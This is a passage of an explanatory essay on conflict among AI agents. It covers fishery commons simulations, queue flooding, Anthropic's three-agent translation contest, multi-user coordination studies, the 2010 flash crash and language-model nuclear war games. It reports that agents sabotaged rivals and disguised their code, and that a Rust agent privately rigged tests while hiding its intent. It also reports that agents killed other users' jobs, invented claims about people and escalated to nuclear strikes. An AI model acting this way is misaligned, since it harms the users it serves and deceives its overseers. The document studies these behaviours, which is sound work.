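The first three conditions make mutual cooperation better than mutual defection, than being exploited, and than an even chance of exploiting or being exploited. The last gives an agent a reason to defect anyway, which is greed if *T* is greater than *R* and fear if *P* is greater than *S*. The restaurant game from earlier satisfies all four conditions, with *R* = 3, *P* = 1, *T* = 5 and *S* = 0.

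By this measure, both games can have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, but agents with larger networks were more aggressive in Gathering, where they fired more, and more cooperative in Wolfpack, where they hunted alone less. Leibo and colleagues explain this difference by arguing that larger networks are better at learning difficult skills. Hitting a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and hunting as a pair is harder than hunting alone.

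Agents that gave more weight to future rewards also defected more in both games. In Gathering, this is probably because removing a rival benefits the shooter only later, when it has the apples to itself. The agents were tiny networks that learned something closer to habits than to plans, so the results can't predict how a language model will behave. But they do show that agents can learn to fight because of scarcity alone.

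### Five agents and a lake

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built a similar test for language models, called GovSim. In its fishery version, five agents share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month has three steps:

1. Every agent privately decides how much to catch, and all the catches happen at once.
2. The agents see what everyone took and can discuss it.
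3. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons.

If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses for good. A run ends after 12 months at the latest.

The table shows the stock at the start of each month if every agent takes 10 tons and if every agent takes 12.

| Month | Each takes 10 | Each takes 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 80 |
| 3 | 100 | 40 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 |

Suppose five agents share a lake with 100 tons of fish, and the fish left after each monthly harvest double before the next. If each agent takes 10 tons a month, 50 tons remain and double back to 100, so the agents can keep fishing at that rate indefinitely. If each takes 12 tons, 40 remain and double to only 80. The second harvest leaves 20, which double to 40. In the third month, the agents try to take 60 tons but there are only 40, so they empty the lake. Each has then caught 12 + 12 + 8 = 32 tons,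 compared with 120 over a full year at the lower rate.

An agent might overfish anyway because the other four bear four-fifths of the resulting loss. Suppose one agent takes an extra ton, which leaves the lake with two tons less the next month. If all five then share equally what the lake can sustain, the group catches one ton less every month from then on, and each agent's share falls by 0.2 tons. The agent that took the extra ton gained 1 ton and loses 0.2 tons a month, so it comes out ahead if fewer than five months remain. An agent that had the lake to itself would lose the full ton each month and break even after one month.

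But this temptation can't explain why agents empty a lake within one month. Piatti and colleagues point out that even a purely selfish agent has to leave enough fish for its own later catches. Agents that destroy the stock at once harm themselves, which suggests that they misunderstand the situation.

### Language models as fishers

AI models from 2024 often exhausted shared resources in simulations. Piatti and colleagues ran three versions of GovSim, in which agents shared a lake, a pasture or a river that their factories polluted. The underlying arithmetic was the same in all three, and each model had five runs per version. In the main results, eight of 13 models never kept the resource going for 12 months, and four of those exhausted it in the first month every time. The best model, GPT-4o, lasted the full year in 53.3% of its runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 46.7% and GPT-4 Turbo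 with 40%.

Several findings suggest that the models failed because they couldn't foresee the consequences. Models that were better at working out the sustainable catch in separate tests kept the resource alive for longer. The researchers also told each agent, in a sentence added to its memory, that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. This lengthened survival by four months on average. The idea came from *universalization*, the moral habit of asking "What if everybody does that?" But the sentence also gave the agents the sustainable amount, so the gain may have come as much from knowing that number as from moral reasoning.

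Communication also helped. Without it, the better models overused the resource by 22% more, and in most of their conversations they agreed on a limit the resource could sustain. But the agreements were fragile. When a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents, the share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, although in some runs the others persuaded the newcomer to take less.

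Newer models do better when fish are plentiful. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3, in a modified fishery. Each of five agents needed 7 tons a month. An agent that caught less had to use its savings, and if those ran out, it starved and left the game permanently. The lake could yield 50 tons a month, and the agents needed only 35. In 72.5% of the 40 runs, the fishery lasted 12 months with at least one agent remaining, and in 52.5% no agent starved.

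Most of the models from 2024 never sustained the resource that long. The comparison is loose, because Rehm's rules are different and the fishery was the easiest of GovSim's three versions. The eight models also didn't include the largest ones available in 2026. Still, almost half of the runs failed even though the lake could easily have fed everyone.

The agents did far worse under scarcity. When the lake's capacity gradually shrank to 65 tons, so that careful management could barely feed all five, they avoided starvation in only 5% of runs. They never avoided it when the capacity shrank to 56 tons. The lake could then yield 28 tons a month, less than the 35 the agents needed, so that version mostly tests how a group handles an unavoidable loss.

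Rehm also let the agents propose laws as short programs, test them and vote on them. Laws that passed stayed in force. In the plentiful lake, this raised the share of runs without starvation from 52.5% to 75%, but the gain isn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. In the shrinking lakes, it made little difference. The agents often proposed removing a member to save the rest, then voted the proposal down. In a controlled test, the same law passed 8% of the time when the preview named the agent to be removed, and 55% of the time when the removal would happen only in a later crisis.

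In the harshest lake, two changes each raised the rate of survival without starvation from 2.5% to 27.5%, but the rate alone doesn't show how differently the agents survived. Agents with extended reasoning succeeded in 11 runs, always by reducing the number of members. Agents that started with a common reserve of 100 units also succeeded in 11 runs, and in ten of those all five members stayed because they shared out the reserve.

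The evidence is also mixed on whether more reasoning makes agents better at sharing. Reasoning can help agents save a resource by dividing it fairly, but it can also lead them to take advantage of one another. In a version of GovSim without messages, agents that tried to predict one another caught 207 tons in total, while agents using the task-dividing method of Yuan and colleagues caught 400. However, *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) cites a 2025 study, SanctSim, in which agents could contribute to a common fund and pay to punish those who didn't. Models built for reasoning were more likely than other models to avoid paying for punishment and to leave contributing to others.

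### When similar agents want the same thing at once

Unlike a lake, a queue or a power grid can be overused today without reducing tomorrow's supply. The danger is that too many agents ask at the same time. Suppose 100 agents share a system with room for 60, and each asks for a place half the time, so average demand is 50. If they decide independently, demand exceeds 60 less than 2% of the time. If they all reason alike and make the same choice, average demand is still 50, but all 100 ask half the time, which overloads the system, and none ask the other half, which leaves it unused.

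*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) tested groups of three or four language-model agents that couldn't communicate. In each round, every agent chose whether to request one unit from a supply that could serve only one or two of them. Larger models overloaded the supply in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%. Agents requesting at random, with average demand equal to the supply, would have overloaded it about 26% of the time with three agents and one unit, or 31% with four agents and two units.

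This random benchmark is a fair measure of safety but not of the agents' skill, because the agents were told to maximise their own points. An agent won a point by requesting when there was room or by holding back during an overload, and otherwise lost one. With three agents and one unit of supply, suppose each agent requests with probability *p*. A request wins if both others hold back, which has probability (1 − *p*)². Holding back wins if both others request, which has probability *p*². These probabilities are equal when *p* is one half, and the supply then overloads half the time.

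Agents that play this game well in their own interest therefore overload the supply almost twice as often as the random benchmark. The smaller models' rate of 53.8% is close to what we would expect from such play. The larger models' rate is higher, but Mori and Johnson used several combinations of agents and capacity and didn't fully control the comparison between model sizes. Some of the models were also old, including GPT-4 Turbo, one of the larger models.

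Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. Agents that had no other way to coordinate wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

Each agent could easily arrive at this behaviour because, when the system accepts a fixed number of jobs, asking more often gets an agent a larger share of them. Once every agent does the same, the shares return to where they began, and the system has millions of useless requests to process. Anthropic doesn't report how many jobs an orderly queue would have completed, so it's less clear how much work these requests prevented. Agents behaved similarly in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where they could talk but all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time.

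Anthropic suggests giving agents a common forum where they can agree on rules for using the system. A forum won't always be enough, because an agent still gains by sending requests more often than the rules allow. The system's owner could also limit how often anyone can send requests. A limit of one request a minute would cut the traffic from an agent that sends 30 requests a second by a factor of 1,800.

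### Three languages for one program

Limits of this kind can't settle a dispute in which only one agent can succeed. In Anthropic's experiment, three copies of a model each had to convert the same Python program into a different programming language. Each worked from its own machine, and the program was on a fourth. At first, none knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 of these contests for each model and let each run for four hours.

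Each agent had a legitimate task from its principal, and nobody had told it to attack the others. But when the agents found their work undone, every model tested quickly assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. They shut down rivals' programs, cut off rivals' access to the shared machine, and disguised their own code as something harmless or as another agent's work. Some of the sabotage ran automatically and restarted itself.

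Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups. A contest ended by *force* if one agent locked the others out, by *passivity* if all but one gave up, and in a *truce* if all three agreed to stop or to settle it another way. The fourth group was contests still unsettled after four hours. Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours.

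Agents made peace when they recognised that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. They left notes apologising for what they had done, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to decide. But the 98% figure describes only how the contests ended. In some of the Mythos runs, one agent locked the others out and later reversed this. On a real system, customers could have lost service in the meantime.

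Agents can also reach a truce that their principals never agreed to. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to find out which language made the program run fastest. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and noted in its private reasoning that it should avoid appearing to choose them for that purpose. It won, and the other two gave up their users' instructions. This was much better than sabotage, but the agents had made a decision that belonged to the program's owners.

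Anthropic concludes that the ability to resolve disputes between agents doesn't simply improve along with a model's other abilities. The more capable models were better at making peace, but also at locking other agents out before they did so. An agent that acts quickly needs to ask early who else is working on the system, because it can do a lot of damage before it finds out.

### One agent for each user, or one for all

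Most people who share something don't want completely incompatible things. They want more than there is, and a sensible compromise would serve most of them. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied this more ordinary kind of conflict as part of Anthropic's fellowship programme for researchers. They compared teams in which every user had a separate agent with a *coordinator*, a single agent that served all the users. They tested up to five models in 77 scenarios across four environments:

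- **Computing budget.** Between 4 and 16 researchers want an agent to run their jobs overnight, and the shared budget can't cover them all. In one scenario, the jobs need 288 million tokens and the budget is 100 million.
- **Merge queue.** Four programmers want their changes added to a shared program before a deadline, but there isn't time to test them all.
- **Clinic.** Urgent patients call a clinic with a full calendar. To book one, an agent has to move a routine appointment and find that patient a new time.
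- **Group orders.** Between 4 and 16 people share a food order or a trip booking, and one of them has a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish.

The table compares coordinators with teams whose agents could message one another. The first two rows show the value each achieved as a share of the best possible result. The clinic row shows how often the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

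| Environment | Opus 5 team | Opus 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Merge queue | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |

In the group orders, the coordinator honoured the particular request about twice as often as the team did. Nine of these requests involved safety, such as eating early because of a medication schedule, and the coordinator honoured those more often too.

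Paliskara and colleagues found that most agents in large teams did nothing, whereas the fishery might lead us to expect them to take too much of the computing budget. In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents did something at some point in the night. In teams of 16, only 10% did, or fewer than two agents per team. Teams also started late and used tokens on jobs they never finished. The researchers think no agent took responsibility for deciding which jobs mattered most.

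Agents running on GPT-5.6 and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking, an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Opus 5 agents never did this. Yet runs with such takeovers usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without them. The score is the total value of finished jobs, so an agent can raise it by killing a less important job that belongs to someone else, though that person may not care that the group did better.

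In the clinic, the gap depended partly on how callers gave the facts. When patients gave all the urgent details in one call, the GPT-5.6 Sol team did almost as well as its coordinator (92.8% against 96.8%). When the details came over several calls, some from relatives, the team fell to 56.9%, while the coordinator fell only to 92.6%. This resembles the hidden-profile problem, in which no member of a group has all the facts.

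But missing information explains only some of the missed cases. When details were scattered, some agent had every relevant fact by the end in 80% of the cases that Opus 5 teams missed, and the agent handling the case did in 57%. These agents often booked the urgent patient on a later day rather than move a routine appointment. Sonnet 5 agents tended instead to offer advice or a place on a waiting list. Perhaps agents avoid taking a slot from another patient because each acts for only one, although the study doesn't test this.

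In the clinic, too, teams from four of the five models did as well or better when they couldn't send messages. The agents could still read shared patient notes and the calendar, so they had another way to pass on information. In the computing environment, where they had no such notes, Opus 5 teams that couldn't send messages achieved only 7% of the best result.

In the group orders, the user's request had reached the agent that placed the order in at least 94% of completed runs. But messages could wait unread while an agent was working, and in a third to a half of the runs, the agent placed the order before seeing the request. Teams also changed other people's choices against their wishes at least once in 65% to 77% of runs, depending on the model. In more than half of the runs with Claude models, an agent made up a claim about somebody, such as a preference it had no evidence for.

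### Different fixes for different failures

Because the causes differed, the same remedy didn't work everywhere. Paliskara and colleagues tested these fixes on the Claude models.

| Environment | What helped | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | An extra agent that leads the team and ranks jobs by value | Better than the coordinator with 4 or 8 users, but not with 16 |
| Merge queue | A lead, a stated order of priority, and a decision on which change to drop | 97% of the best value |
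| Clinic | Instructions to book urgent patients the same day and to act on facts from any caller | 95.3% success for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5 |
| Group orders | Software that blocks an order until the agent has read its messages | 73.1% of failed Opus 5 runs succeeded on a second try, against 45.5% without it |

In the merge queue, Opus 5 agents did about as well without a lead if they knew the order of priority, and so did Sonnet 5 agents if they also knew which change to drop. The stated priority replaced negotiation. In the group orders, allowing only a lead to place the order hardly helped, raising Opus 5's success on a second try from 45.5% to 47.4%, because a lead that hasn't read its messages makes the same mistake as any other agent.

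With the instructions, the clinic teams did much better than the coordinators, but the coordinators didn't have the same instructions and might have improved with them too. The result still suggests that much of the clinic's problem was that agents were unsure what they were allowed to do to another patient's appointment. A person who runs the clinic can explain those rules in a few sentences.

Fixes like these require knowing in advance what will go wrong. To help other researchers look for such failures, Paliskara and colleagues prepared MAMUBench, a benchmark of 74 scenarios from three of the environments, excluding the merge queue. Running every scenario once with a team of Opus 5 agents uses about 3.4 billion tokens, which is more than most researchers can afford. This makes it hard to test many fixes, or to repeat runs often enough to be sure one worked.

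### Did the experiments force the clash?

One could argue that these agents failed because researchers put them in situations where failure was likely. A competent manager would not give three programmers contradictory orders and full control of the same machine, or run a queue without limits. In ordinary work, agents could ask their users, consult a schedule or talk to one another.

The objection considerably weakens the queue result. The agents flooded the system when they had no other way to coordinate, and the striking figures come from a single run, so the result isn't evidence that agents would flood a well-run queue. Operators of shared computers already limit access because people overuse them too. The result is a reason to keep those limits for agents, and perhaps to tighten them, since an agent can write a program that sends thousands of requests a minute.

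It is less convincing for the contest over languages. The instructions made it impossible for all three agents to succeed, but they didn't require sabotage. An agent could stop and report the conflict, and many eventually did. With the same set-up, nearly every run with one model ended in a truce, while runs with others mostly ended in force or stalemate, so the outcome depended heavily on the agents. Anthropic says behaviour in a real deployment inspired the experiment, though it doesn't say how often such conflicts happen. Two departments could unknowingly cause such a conflict if each sent an agent to change the same system.

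*Worse Together* answers more of the objection, because its agents could communicate and its scenarios allowed for compromise. The coordinator faced the same shortages and usually did much better, so scarcity can't explain the whole gap. But the coordinator also had the advantage of receiving every user's request in a single context and not needing to negotiate with anyone, which would be hard to reproduce outside a laboratory. Competing firms wouldn't show all their plans to one agent, and patients might not want to share their details with it.

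Some of the failures also depend on particular software. An ordering service that asked everyone to confirm before payment would prevent many of the mistakes in the group orders. The figures for invented claims and takeovers rely on a Claude model's judgments, which the researchers didn't check against human judgments. None of these studies gave the same tasks to people, who also overspend shared budgets and make mistakes in group orders.

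In other ways, these experiments may be easier than real use. Almost all the groups consisted of copies of one model, which may understand one another more easily than different models would. In *Worse Together*, no user told an agent to exaggerate how urgent a job was or to take as much as it could get. Users who pay for their own agents will have reasons to give such instructions, and the greedy newcomer in GovSim showed how much damage one such agent can do.

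The fixes also assume that somebody is in charge. A laboratory can appoint a lead for its computing budget, and a clinic can tell every agent what counts as urgent. Paliskara and colleagues acknowledge that a lead isn't always available when nobody planned for the agents to meet.

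## Escalation between automated systems in trading and war

Rival trading firms and hostile governments have no common manager to set priorities for their systems, but the systems still react to one another, sometimes within a fraction of a second. *Escalation* is a sequence in which each side's response raises the level of force or risk. The coding agents with conflicting instructions escalated after mistaking one another's work for sabotage.

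Suppose two automated defences, A and B, each respond to the other's last move. A's responses are 1.5 times as strong as the move that provoked them, and B's are 0.6 times as strong. A round, with one response from each, multiplies the strength of the moves by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so the dispute dies down. If B's programmers raise its ratio to 0.8, each round multiplies the strength by 1.2, and after ten rounds the moves are about six times as strong. B's programmers could still reasonably call it restrained, because each of its responses is weaker than the move that provoked it.

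Engineers call the multiplier for a full round the loop's *gain*. The loop grows if the gain is above 1, and nobody can calculate it by examining only one of the systems. Speed affects whether anyone can stop the loop, though not whether it grows. At one round a day, ten rounds leave more than a week for a phone call, but at one a second they take about ten seconds, which is too short for a call.

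### The crash of 6 May 2010

The flash crash began in the market for the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The E-mini trades only on an electronic exchange run by the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, and each contract was then worth about $50,000. The timeline below is in New York time and mainly follows *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the US agencies that regulate futures and securities.

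| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Each minute, the program aims to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. |
| 2:32–2:41 | Fast trading programs and other buyers absorb the sales. |
| 2:41–2:44 | The fast programs sell about 2,000 of the contracts they have accumulated, and prices fall further. |
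| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | The fast programs trade over 27,000 contracts, many of them with one another, but their combined holdings grow by only about 200. |
| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remain, under 1% of the level that morning. An automatic safeguard stops trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and prices steady and then rise. |
| 2:51 | The fund's program stops selling. |
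| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its price before the drop. |

In preliminary SEC figures (2010), the S&P 500 was down 1.8% for the day at 2:00, 4.4% at 2:40, and 8.6% at its lowest a few minutes later. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* notes that the fund's program kept selling after the market began to rise.

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) used records of every E-mini trade that day and on the three days before it to identify 16 accounts as high-frequency traders. Together, these accounts handled about a third of the volume on an ordinary day. High-frequency traders buy and sell constantly but hold very little at a time. Their combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts, so they couldn't absorb an order to sell 75,000. Once they held as much as they were willing to, they had to sell too, which added to the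 pressure from the fund.

Kirilenko and colleagues found that the relationship between high-frequency traders' holdings and prices was essentially the same during the fall as on the previous days, so the traders hadn't panicked or malfunctioned. Someone testing these programs in a normal market would have seen the same behaviour and had little reason to object to it. In a 2014 version of the study, the researchers concluded that high-frequency traders hadn't caused the crash but had contributed to it by demanding immediate trades ahead of slower participants.

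Traders also had little warning. An SEC official later explained that orders close to the current price had looked stable for most of the afternoon. The gap between the best buying and selling prices stayed narrow even as both fell quickly.

### How the selling sped itself up

A program that sells a fixed share of recent volume relies on the assumption that high volume means plenty of buyers. *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* (Kyle, 2014) describes how this assumption failed. High-frequency traders passed the same contracts back and forth, which raised the volume without adding lasting demand, and a fund's program responded by selling faster.

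Suppose other traders exchange 10,000 contracts a minute, and a program sells 9% of the previous minute's total volume. That total includes the program's own sales and every resale of those contracts. The table shows how many contracts the program sells each minute if fast traders resell each one 0, 5 or 15 times within the minute.

| Minute | No resales | 5 resales | 15 resales |
|---|---|---|---|
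| 1 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 981 | 1,386 | 2,196 |
| 3 | 988 | 1,648 | 4,062 |
| 4 | 989 | 1,790 | 6,750 |
| 5 | 989 | 1,867 | 10,619 |

If the program sells *S* contracts in one minute and fast traders resell each one *k* times, it sells 0.09 × (10,000 + (1 + *k*)*S*) in the next. Each extra contract it sells therefore adds 0.09(1 + *k*) contracts to its sales a minute later. With no resales, this gain is 0.09, and sales level off almost at once. With 5 resales, it is 0.54, and sales level off at about 1,957 a minute. With 15, it is 1.44, and sales keep growing. Sales stop leveling off once the gain reaches 1, which happens at just over ten resales per contract. The fund's programmers couldn't have found this threshold by studying only their own program, because *k* depends on how other firms' programs behave.

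The example leaves out prices. In a real market, a large enough fall in price attracts buyers, and the program stops when it has nothing left to sell. But the actual sale took only 19 minutes. On the three days before the crash, traders exchanged about 2.4 million E-mini contracts in each 405-minute session. At that rate, a program selling 9% of the volume would sell about 530 contracts a minute and need roughly two hours and twenty minutes to sell 75,000. Resales explain only part of the difference, because trading was already unusually heavy that afternoon.

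Experts still disagree about how much the fund's order mattered. Kirilenko and colleagues cite an analysis by the data company Nanex, which argued that the program only posted offers and waited for buyers. Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of the fund's sell orders took whatever price was available. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* points out that the fund could instead have sold the contracts as a single block or had a person manage the sale, and a person would probably have noticed the price.

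Most of these programs were not learned agents. The fund's program followed a simple, fixed rule, and hand-written strategies were the norm in 2010. The crash is therefore strong evidence that separately designed programs can harm a market together, but it provides little evidence about how learned agents would behave. A learned agent might sell more slowly in a falling market because it had learned that selling there is expensive. It might also learn to profit from other programs' predictable reactions.

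The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that firms using similar AI models might take similar positions and so amplify price swings. It added that a model could learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. The committee did not report that AI agents had already caused a crash.

### What a pause can do

A five-second pause in trading was enough to stop the fall in the E-mini. During the pause, traders could place, change or cancel orders, but the exchange carried out no trades. Fast traders could no longer trade contracts back and forth, and buyers had time to submit orders before the next price was set. The safeguard worked automatically, so nobody had to understand what was happening.

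A pause in one market can't protect connected markets that keep running. After the pause in E-mini trading, many individual shares and funds kept falling even once the E-mini had begun to recover, partly because falling prices triggered customers' standing orders to sell. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 companies and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.

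Within weeks, the SEC was working with the exchanges on limits for individual stocks. Under the system that followed in 2013, most US shares can trade only within a band around their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. A separate rule halts the whole stock market if the S&P 500 falls by 7% or 13% in a day, and closes it for the day after a fall of 20%. Exchanges applied the 7% halt four times in March 2020.

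These rules make another fall like the one in 2010 less likely, but they haven't ended sudden crashes. Kirilenko and colleagues mention a sharp swing in the market for US government bonds in October 2014. On 24 August 2015, exchanges paused trading in individual shares and funds more than a thousand times, and some funds still traded far below the value of the shares they held. A pause gives traders time to reconsider, but it can also leave them unable to trade or to tell what something is worth.

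Pauses work as well as they do because an exchange can stop every participant at once. No institution can do this for two armies.

### Why states that want peace may still fight

A state can provoke an attack by trying to protect itself. If it moves missiles closer to its border for defence, its neighbour can't be sure they won't be used to attack. The neighbour strengthens its own forces, which makes the first state feel less safe. Political scientists call this the *security dilemma*. Automated systems can make it worse if they respond to movements faster than diplomats can explain them.

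War can also start without a misunderstanding. In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states would fight, since war is expensive and both sides could save the cost by agreeing to the likely result. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each 10. Each expects 50 − 10 = 40 from war, so any split that gives each side more than 40 is better for both.

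Fearon argued that such bargains can fail for two main reasons. States have private information about their strength and reason to exaggerate it, so each may misjudge what the other would accept. They may also face a *commitment problem*, in which both would gain from a deal but at least one would later have reason to break it.

An advantage to striking first can create this problem. Suppose whoever attacks first wins 70% of the time. Each state then expects 70 − 10 = 60 from a surprise attack, and 100 can't be divided so that both get at least 60. If each side loses 10 by fighting, every peaceful split fails once the first attacker's chance of winning exceeds 60%. Faster weapons can therefore make war more likely if they increase the benefit of moving first, even when neither government's goals change.

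A shift in power can have the same effect. Suppose one state's chance of winning will rise from 50% to 80% next year. It could then expect 70 from war and would refuse to settle for less, leaving its rival at most 30. The rival can expect 40 from fighting now. A lasting deal that gave the rival 45 would be better for both than fighting now, but the rival knows that the rising state would gain by breaking the deal next year.

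### Retaliation without a human decision

Automation can also solve a commitment problem. A government may threaten to destroy any country that attacks it with nuclear weapons, but after an attack, retaliation would kill millions of people without saving its own. An enemy might therefore doubt the threat, but would have less reason to if a machine will launch the missiles regardless. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments on human participants by Schwartz and Horowitz, which suggest that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they reduce human control.

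The same feature makes a mistake much more dangerous. Suppose the chance of a deliberate nuclear attack is 1% a year, and automated retaliation reduces it to 0.2%. This makes the country safer only if the chance that the system launches by mistake is below 0.8% a year. Nobody can measure either the reduction or the chance of a mistaken launch in practice. Decades without an attack might mean that the threat works or that nobody wanted to attack, and a system that has never launched by mistake could still do so next year.

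In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were approaching. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve more missiles. He was right. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had misled the satellites. A system built to retaliate without a human decision would have needed another way to recognize the false alarm. If both sides had such systems, one false alarm could lead to a real launch, which the other side's system would correctly identify as an attack.

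### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers began testing language models in war games several years before Payne's study. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had language models control eight simulated nations. They tested five models and found escalation even in runs that started without a conflict. Those models are now old, and Payne describes the scenarios as simplified. He also cites a 2024 comparison by Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The way the scenario was presented strongly affected the models' behavior.

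Payne's own study tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. One country had better technology and more nuclear weapons, and the other had a much larger army. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, both models went through the same steps without seeing the other's current choice:

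1. Assess the situation, the opponent and their own judgment.
2. Predict the opponent's next action.
3. Announce an intended action and choose a real one, which could be different.

The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on cities. The side that escalated further generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear-level actions also had a 5% to 15% chance of being accidentally replaced with something more extreme, and only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

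Twelve games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and nine had only a general limit of 40 turns. The table's win counts exclude games between identical models, but its percentages include them.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Reached the level of a limited nuclear strike or higher | 86% | 64% | 79% |
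| Reached the level of threatening cities or higher | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 14% | 7% |

At least one side reached the level of a limited nuclear strike in 95% of games. Payne describes this as tactical nuclear use, but the figure may be slightly too high because it includes every action ranked above a limited strike, and two of those are only threats to attack cities.

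Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes. No model chose any of the eight concessions, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The most conciliatory action any model took was to return its forces to their original positions, which made up 6.9% of choices.

GPT-5.2 showed the sharpest contrast between games with and without a deadline. Without one, it was usually restrained, and its opponents learned that they could escalate safely. With one, it reached the level of a limited nuclear strike in every game. In one 20-turn game, GPT-5.2 had repeatedly threatened stronger action than it took, so Gemini predicted a conventional attack on turn 19. GPT-5.2 instead chose several nuclear strikes on military targets, and an accident turned them into all-out nuclear war.

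GPT-5.2's other all-out war was also accidental. According to the paper's main text, it chose less extreme actions in both cases, although some footnotes say it chose all-out war. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out nuclear war deliberately.

The models sometimes identified the escalation loop they were in. In one game, Claude noted that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for an attack, and it de-escalated. In another, playing against a copy of itself, it described a dangerous spiral and then escalated sharply, reasoning that backing down might encourage other rivals. Models that had caused an accident also considered exploiting the opponent's uncertainty, although they could have publicly said it was a mistake.

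### How much the game explains

Payne's scenarios gave the models strong reasons to escalate. In one, the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack and "the side that hesitates faces total annihilation". Another stated that when a nation's survival was at stake, "all options must be considered". Even in the alliance scenario, backing down would cause allies to defect. The rules also made threats against cities count for much less until someone had used nuclear weapons.

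Making concessions did little to help a model win this game, so the lack of concessions is weak evidence about how models would handle a real crisis. The high rate of nuclear use is also hard to interpret without a comparison to human players given the same instructions and scoring, because people take risks in board games that they would not take with real armies.

But the instructions can't explain why the models behaved so differently. In the alliance scenario, Claude and Gemini quickly reached the level of nuclear strikes, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without going further than saying that they were considering nuclear weapons. If the game had forced escalation, this pair should have escalated too. The choice of model can therefore matter as much as the situation, and a government may not know which model its rival uses.

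The effect of deadlines is less certain because the games with deadlines also had different stories. Two of them involved a threat to the country's survival, which might have caused the change on its own. But GPT-5.2 also reached the level of nuclear strikes in a dispute over mineral rights, where the main pressure was that whoever held more territory on turn 15 would get everything. Running the same story with and without a deadline would settle the question. Payne acknowledges this problem and the small number of games.

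If prompts can encourage escalation, other prompts may reduce it. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) argues that simple, non-technical changes to how people use the models can substantially reduce escalation in a war game. Such changes could help a government that wants a cautious adviser, but they don't help much if a rival uses different instructions, or if officials remove the cautious ones during a crisis because they think restraint is making them lose.

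AI advisers don't tire, but they can still misjudge a rival. Payne found that the models usually predicted their opponents fairly well, though some of their worst errors came when a deadline changed how an opponent behaved. In one game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won. Human leaders make the same kind of mistake, and the study didn't measure whether people or AI models make it more often.

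Payne also suggests that models may lack the fear that helped restrain the American and Soviet leaders during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Fear can make people misread a situation, but it also gives them a strong reason to look for a way out, so a model without fear isn't necessarily a safer adviser on nuclear war than a frightened person.

### Keeping people in charge

The most important objection to these war games is that governments don't plan to let language models decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Payne agrees that nobody proposes this, but he expects AI systems to become more involved in choosing targets, judging how far a rival will escalate and communicating during a crisis. An official who has ten minutes to decide may depend heavily on such a system even if only the official can give the order.

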